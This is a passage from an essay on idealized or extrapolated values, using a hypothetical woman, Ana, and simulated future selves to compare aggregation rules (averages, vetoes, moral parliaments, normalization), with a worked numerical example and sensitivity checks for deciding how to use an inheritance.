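We can roughly estimate the benefit of waiting. Suppose the right use of the inheritance would be worth 10 to Ana and the wrong one 4, and she is now 60% confident about which is right. Acting today is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4, or 7.6. If waiting a year would raise her confidence to 80%, acting then would be worth 8.8. She should wait if the delay itself would lose less than 1.2 of that value, for instance because a hospice can manage without her money until next year, but probably not if the hospice will close by then.

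Parenthood is harder because the option gradually disappears. At 30, Ana can wait a few years and still have a good chance of conceiving. If she keeps waiting for the older Anas to agree, she will eventually be too old to conceive, and will have followed the advice of those who wanted no children without ever deciding to. Freezing her eggs might give her more time, but it costs money and guarantees nothing.

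Ana could treat letting an option expire as an action that also needs support. At 36, she might ask whether enough older Anas favour giving up the chance of motherhood, using the same threshold as for choosing it. But neither choice may well reach the threshold. In that case the rule would not help her decide, and she would have to combine the answers in some other way or make up her own mind.

Keeping options open also affects the people who are waiting. *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* points out that an AI's actions inevitably influence people, and so probably their later values. It also objects that serving predicted future values means serving present ones less fully, even though the predictions may be wrong. It favors letting people's present values guide how the AI influences their later ones.

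Ana's values might change while the money sits in the bank. Relatives who hope for a share may become more attentive, and she may get used to thinking of herself as rich. The simulator can test for this by comparing runs in which she waits five years with runs in which she doesn't learn of the inheritance until five years later. If waiting makes most of the simulated Anas suspicious of their families, it isn't a neutral way to find out what she would want.

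Letting everyone go their own way has the same problem on a larger scale. A commenter on *CEV* proposed that an AI should carry out each community's extrapolated wishes separately. Another worried that this would make the separation permanent, even if people later learned something that made them reject it. Still, some arrangements are much easier to undo than others. A savings account leaves Ana more choices than a trust she can never change.

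### When a few lives can block everything

If we act only when every run agrees, the result depends on how many runs we do. Suppose 2% of the lives Ana could have would lead her to oppose giving money to the hospice. The chance that none of the runs leads her to oppose it is 67% with 20 runs, but only about 2% with 200. A charity could therefore make unanimous support more likely by running fewer lives.

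A percentage avoids this problem, because more runs make the estimate more accurate without making the threshold harder to reach. But any percentage is somewhat arbitrary, and it would be strange if 90% agreement entitled someone to act for Ana and 89% didn't. She can reduce the difficulty by setting the threshold before she sees the results and making it higher for actions she can't undo. She can also test whether the recommendation depends on the threshold by checking if it would change at 80% or 95%.

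How we describe the options matters just as much. Perhaps 90% of the older Anas want to help someone outside the family, but no more than 15% name the same cause. We can nearly always find agreement by being vague enough. For example, "do something worthwhile" might get 100%. The simulator should therefore measure agreement on actions Ana could actually take. Yudkowsky's rule also helps, because it requires more agreement for more specific plans.

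A few objectors may sometimes deserve to win. Arbital gives the example of people who care deeply about animals. Most of humanity probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a future with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. This reasoning depends on the majority having little to lose. If 5% of the older Anas hate the idea of a luxury car and the others would only slightly enjoy one, Ana shouldn't buy it, but the same 5% shouldn't be able to stop her paying for a child's treatment.

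Arbital also considers a case in which 90% of extrapolated people would gain so much from owning artificial people as slaves that even strong opposition from the rest couldn't outweigh it. The contributors could then reject the result in their yes-or-no check, and the procedure would run again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If the contributors rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down safely. The check could prevent a disaster, but it gives the people who built the AI a power that others don't have.

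A veto rule can block every option, including doing nothing. Suppose Ana has ten options, one of which is leaving the money in the bank, and a different tenth of the older Anas strongly opposes each one. If opposition from 10% is enough for a veto, all ten options are blocked. We could exempt leaving the money in the bank from the veto, but then the Anas who want her to act quickly would have good reason to complain.

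Harmful minorities can gain even more power through bargaining. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a danger in Bostrom's original version of the moral parliament, which gives one randomly chosen delegate complete control if the delegates can't agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome would be good. Even if every other possible dictator would create that best outcome, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to an ordinary person. This is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would do better to give the 1% nearly everything in exchange for not creating a hell. Similarly, if one run in a hundred ends with an Ana who wants to ruin her sister, the 30-year-old shouldn't have to make concessions to that Ana to protect her sister.

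### Choosing which Anas to listen to

The older Anas can be useful without agreeing on one best life. If none of them would spend the inheritance on persecuting an old rival, doing so would be a mistake for Ana, even if there is no answer to whether she should prefer a new life to a hospice. An idealizing subjectivist can accept that what is valuable for Ana is vague, as many familiar distinctions are. Some men are clearly bald, for example, though we can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. But accepting this vagueness leaves some of Ana's most important choices unsettled.

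Extrapolating in small steps can give more guidance. The 30-year-old Ana might trust a version of herself who has slept properly and talked to her friends for a month, and that version might trust one who has spent a further year thinking. Each version approves the next step in advance, whereas a victim of brainwashing approves only afterwards. This works best at first, when there are obvious problems to fix, such as exhaustion or a threat from someone who wants the money. After a few such steps, the later versions face the same hard question of which kinds of change are improvements.

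Small changes can also add up to a large one. If each step has a 97% chance of preserving something that Ana now cares about, and the chances are independent, thirty steps have only a 40% chance of preserving it. She might have approved of each step and still be horrified by the result.

Some people argue that it is rational for Ana to bet that all the ways of reflecting would lead her to the same values. If they would, she loses something important by ignoring those values. If they wouldn't, there is no right answer to miss, so she loses nothing by deferring to one of them. But this second claim is plausible only if she has no firm values already. If she is deeply committed to supporting her sister, following an arbitrary run that abandons this commitment would be a loss by her present standards.

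Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ana's runs converge, and that following them would then be worth 10 more to her than following her present convictions. If she had nothing to lose when they didn't converge, promising to follow them would be worth 2 on average. If deferring to an arbitrary run would leave her 5 worse off, the promise would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −2. Ana can do better by looking at the runs before she promises to follow them. Even then, she shouldn't automatically follow runs that agree, because a bliss machine could make all the older Anas agree.

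*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* distinguishes several things people may mean when they say they are morally uncertain. They may plan to defer to what they would conclude after moral reflection, but not know what that is. Their values may be under-defined, deliberately or by accident. Or they may be unsure whether there are objective moral facts, and be betting that there are. If Ana's values are firm about her sister but under-defined about charity, she could keep her commitment to her sister and use her runs to help her decide about charity. *The Life-Goals Framework* argues that people's life goals differ, so another person might reasonably protect a different commitment, or none.

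Deferring to a better-informed self has to end in a decision. Suppose Ana believes she should do whatever she would choose if she were fully informed, and then becomes fully informed. Her rule now tells her to do whatever she chooses, so she has to choose without its help. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about humanity when he writes that we can't ask our volitions for an answer if asking them is the only procedure we know. He thinks there is probably no grand unifying moral theory for us to find, and that we will have to reach an answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

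The 30-year-old could make some of these choices before she is fully informed. She can treat the older Anas as advisors and give more weight to those whose reasons she understands and whose lives she admires. Choosing a career differs from picking one of two identical apples, even if neither choice has a single correct answer, because she can give reasons for the career and be glad or sorry about what it makes of her. This difference is a reply to critics who may call her choice arbitrary if there is no independent standard for whom to admire.

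This gives up part of the appeal of idealizing subjectivism, which was supposed to determine what is valuable for Ana whether or not she accepted it. It also gives someone acting for her another reason to hand back the decisions on which the runs diverge, since choosing among the Anas is partly choosing who she will be. She may even reject something they all agree on. If every run ended with an Ana who despised her sister, the 30-year-old Ana could take that as a warning and use some of the money to stay close to her.

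## A worked case with numbers

Suppose Ana has fixed her list of experiences and run 100 simulated lives, and now has to decide what to do with the inheritance. Every number in this example is invented. They illustrate how the procedure works and where it can go wrong, but they aren't evidence about what anyone would come to value.

Each older Ana divides 100 points among people close to her, strangers in need and her own work, according to how much she cares about each. The answers form three groups:

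| Group | Runs | People close to her | Strangers in need | Her own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-minded | 60 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Aid-minded | 25 | 20 | 65 | 15 |
| Work-minded | 15 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

To keep the sums short, we drop the option of spending everything on a new life and add one that divides the money. The next table gives the share of each good that an option delivers, where 1 is the most that the whole inheritance could do for it:

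| Option | People close to her | Strangers in need | Her own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family: keep it all for children and relatives | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Aid: give it all away | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Mixed: divide it three ways | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Mixed can deliver 0.6 to both relatives and strangers because the first part of the money pays for what they need most. Ana's work gets 0.3 even if she spends nothing on it, because she can continue it in her spare time.

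An option's score is the sum of each weight times the share delivered. For a family-minded Ana, Family scores 70 × 1 + 15 × 0 + 15 × 0.3, or 74.5. The full set is:

| Option | Family-minded (60 runs) | Aid-minded (25) | Work-minded (15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 74.5 | 24.5 | 48 | 58.0 |
| Aid | 19.5 | 69.5 | 28 | 33.3 |
| Mixed | 58.5 | 58.5 | 54 | 57.8 |

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, which helps donors who are unsure about ethics, calculates its scores in much the same way. It combines the weight of each kind of value in a moral outlook with how much of a charitable project's benefit is of that kind.

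### One set of runs, several winners

Family wins on the average, by 58.0 to 57.8. It also wins a majority vote, because the 60 family-minded Anas rank it first.

Every Ana had 100 points to hand out, so when we average their points, we assume they all care equally much in total. If the aid-minded Anas cared just 3% more strongly about everything, Mixed would win.

Range normalization instead rescales each group's scores to run from 0 to 1. Mixed then gets 0.709 from the family-minded Anas, 0.756 from the aid-minded and 1 from the work-minded, and beats Family by 0.764 to 0.715. An original point from a work-minded Ana now counts about twice as much as one from a family-minded Ana, because the work-minded scores spanned only 26 points (28 to 54) and the family-minded scores spanned 55 (19.5 to 74.5).

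As with burning the money, though, the result depends on an option that has little chance of winning. If we remove Aid, each group scores one of the two remaining options 1 and the other 0, and Family wins by 0.60 to 0.40. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends setting the scale across all the decisions a person might face, which would avoid this problem, but acknowledges that we will often have little idea where an option falls on such a broad scale. It also favors variance normalization, under which Mixed again wins with Aid included, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

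If we weight each group equally, however many runs it contains, Mixed averages 57 and Family 49. This ranking depends on how we count outlooks. Mixed stays ahead if we split the family-minded Anas into two outlooks, such as those devoted to their children and those devoted to their parents, but Family moves ahead if we split them into three.

Suppose next that a score of 50 is good enough. Mixed is the only option that reaches 50 in every group, and the same is true for any threshold from 25 to 54. Above 54, no option passes. Only the work-minded Anas think Mixed is the best option. Yudkowsky accepts this feature of satisficing, and says that a solution that is good enough across the whole spread of possibilities may not be the best decision for any individual.

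A lottery weighted by first choices gives Family a 60% chance, Aid 25% and Mixed 15%. If we valued the lottery by its average result, it would score 51.8, well below either Family or Mixed. Mixed would also lose its entire 15% if we added a fourth option that spent everything on Ana's work and delivered 0, 0 and 1, because the work-minded Anas would score that option 60 and put it first.

The lot can also serve as a threat in a parliament of Anas, as in the system that Newberry and Ord favour. Before the draw, a family-minded Ana's expected score is 0.6 × 74.5 + 0.25 × 19.5 + 0.15 × 58.5 = 58.35. A guarantee of Mixed gives her 58.5, so she should accept it if she cares only about her expected score. The aid-minded Anas would gain much more from the deal (58.5 instead of 40.85), and so would the work-minded (54 instead of 43.9). But if 61 runs had ended with a family-minded Ana, the family-minded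 Anas would do slightly better to refuse.

We chose these numbers to make the contest between Family and Mixed close, but rules can disagree on less contrived inputs too. Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to model the moral views of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It then compared nine hypothetical projects under different rules. Following only the most popular outlook sent the money to preventing global catastrophes. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and three other methods spread the money across several causes.

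### How much a lead of 0.2 is worth

Family's 0.2-point lead over Mixed is the average of large differences that nearly cancel. Family scores 16 points higher than Mixed when Ana is family-minded, 34 lower when she is aid-minded and 6 lower when she is work-minded. The standard deviation of this gap across the runs is about 21.2 points. With 100 independent runs, the standard error of the average gap is 21.2 ÷ √100, or about 2.1, which is about ten times the lead.

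If the true gap were 0.2, a new set of 100 runs would put Mixed ahead about 46% of the time. Ana would need about 45,000 runs to make the gap two standard errors, but she has little reason to do them, because if the true gap is that small, the two options are almost equally good by this measure. With about 1,800 runs, she could estimate the gap to within a point either way, and if it were still close to zero, she could choose on other grounds.

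The other verdicts need different numbers of runs. If the true share of family-minded Anas is 60%, they will form a majority in about 97% of sets of 100 runs. Mixed's lead on the rescaled scores is 1.1 standard errors, and about 330 runs would bring it to two. The good-enough rule could give the wrong verdict if the runs miss a kind of Ana who scores Mixed below 50. If 3% of Ana's possible lives led her to do so, a set of 100 runs would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

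Researchers often don't explain why they chose a particular number of simulation runs. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviewed published studies and found that only four of the 87 that reported the number justified it. One of the four justifications was to keep the computing time reasonable.

Fixing the number of runs in advance also protects against a simple kind of cheating in Ana's case. Family and Mixed are so close that the lead could easily change several times as the runs come in, and whoever runs the simulator could stop when their favourite was ahead. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a study of methods for predicting patients' risks, avoided this by using a small pilot to set its numbers of runs, then keeping to them whatever the main results were.

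More runs won't correct a mistake about what the options would do. The average Ana gives 51.5 of her 100 points to people close to her, so raising what Mixed delivers to them from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about half a point to its score, enough to put it ahead of Family. Nobody could estimate the effect of an inheritance on a family to within 0.01, so even with perfect knowledge of Ana's future values, we couldn't tell which option has the higher average score.

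### Changing how many runs include motherhood

So far we have treated the 60, 25 and 15 runs as facts about Ana, but they also depend on what we put into her simulated lives. Suppose two thirds of the runs include parenthood, and the groups divide like this:

| | Family-minded | Aid-minded | Work-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with parenthood | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Runs without parenthood | 40% | 35% | 25% |
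| All runs | 60% | 25% | 15% |

Among the mothers, Family beats Mixed by 3.8 points on average. Among the Anas without children, Mixed beats Family by 7. If a share s of the runs includes parenthood, Family's average lead is

3.8s − 7(1 − s) = 10.8s − 7

The lead disappears when s is about 65%. The actual share is 67%, so making two or three of the 100 lives childless would reverse the result. A researcher comparing the two kinds of life might reasonably include parenthood in half of the runs. Mixed would then win by 1.6 points, although nothing about Ana had changed.

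If we think of the older Anas as people she could become, the right share is her real chance of having children. We would have to know this chance to within a couple of percentage points to choose between Family and Mixed by their averages, and the chance may depend on which she chooses. Suppose that keeping all the money for a family raises her chance of having children to 80%, while dividing it leaves the chance at two thirds. Over the lives that would follow from each choice, Family then averages 59.6 and Mixed averages 57.8. Family's lead grows from 0.2 to 1.7, partly because choosing Family makes Ana more likely to become someone who approves of it.

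The rules respond very differently to the share of runs with parenthood:

| Rule | 50% with parenthood | 67% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Mixed | Family | Family |
| Average after rescaling from 0 to 1 | Mixed | Mixed | Family |
| Majority | Family | Family | Family |
| Equal say for each group | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| At least 50 in every group | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

On the rescaled scores, Family wins only if more than about 87% of the runs include parenthood. The family-minded Anas keep their majority as long as that share is above a third. The last two rules ignore how many runs each group has, so their answers don't change as long as all three groups appear.

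Mixed wins in nine of the 15 cells, but this doesn't settle the matter, because counting cells is another voting rule and adding a column could change its result. The table is more useful for showing Ana what she has to decide. She needs a good estimate of her chance of having children if she thinks the older Anas should count in proportion to how likely they are, but not if she only wants something that none of them would find unacceptable.

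Aid doesn't win any cell. About 77% of the runs would have to end with an aid-minded Ana for Aid to beat Mixed on the average score, if the other runs kept their present proportions, but only 25% do. Ana can therefore be fairly confident that she shouldn't give everything away, though a list with other experiences, such as years of work in a refugee camp, might produce many more aid-minded Anas.

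### A checklist for a reported result

Psychologists call this kind of test a *multiverse analysis*. Researchers repeat an analysis with every reasonable combination of the choices they could have made. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) applied this method to two published studies of whether women's fertility during the menstrual cycle affects their religious and political attitudes. The first study had reported a statistically significant result for religion. Steegen and colleagues processed its data in 120 defensible ways, for example by counting different days as fertile, and only seven gave a significant result.

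They point out that such a test is still necessary when every choice is fixed in advance, because readers still see the result of only one combination.

Someone who hears that "Ana's extrapolated values favour Family" could ask:

- Which experiences were on the list, who chose them, and what share of the runs included each one?
- In what orders did the experiences come? If another order turned just one of the 60 family-minded Anas into an aid-minded one, Mixed would win on the average by 0.3.
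- How many runs were there, did anyone fix the number beforehand, and how large is the standard error of the gap between the top two options?
- Did the answers form clusters, how many runs were in each, and would it matter if we split or merged them?
- What puts the different Anas' scores on one scale, and does the winner change when we remove an option that was going to lose?
- Which rule turned the scores into a decision, and did Ana choose it before she saw them?
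- Does the verdict survive when we change each of these in turn, and then two at a time? "Don't give everything away" survives every change we made to Ana's numbers, but "choose Family over Mixed" doesn't.
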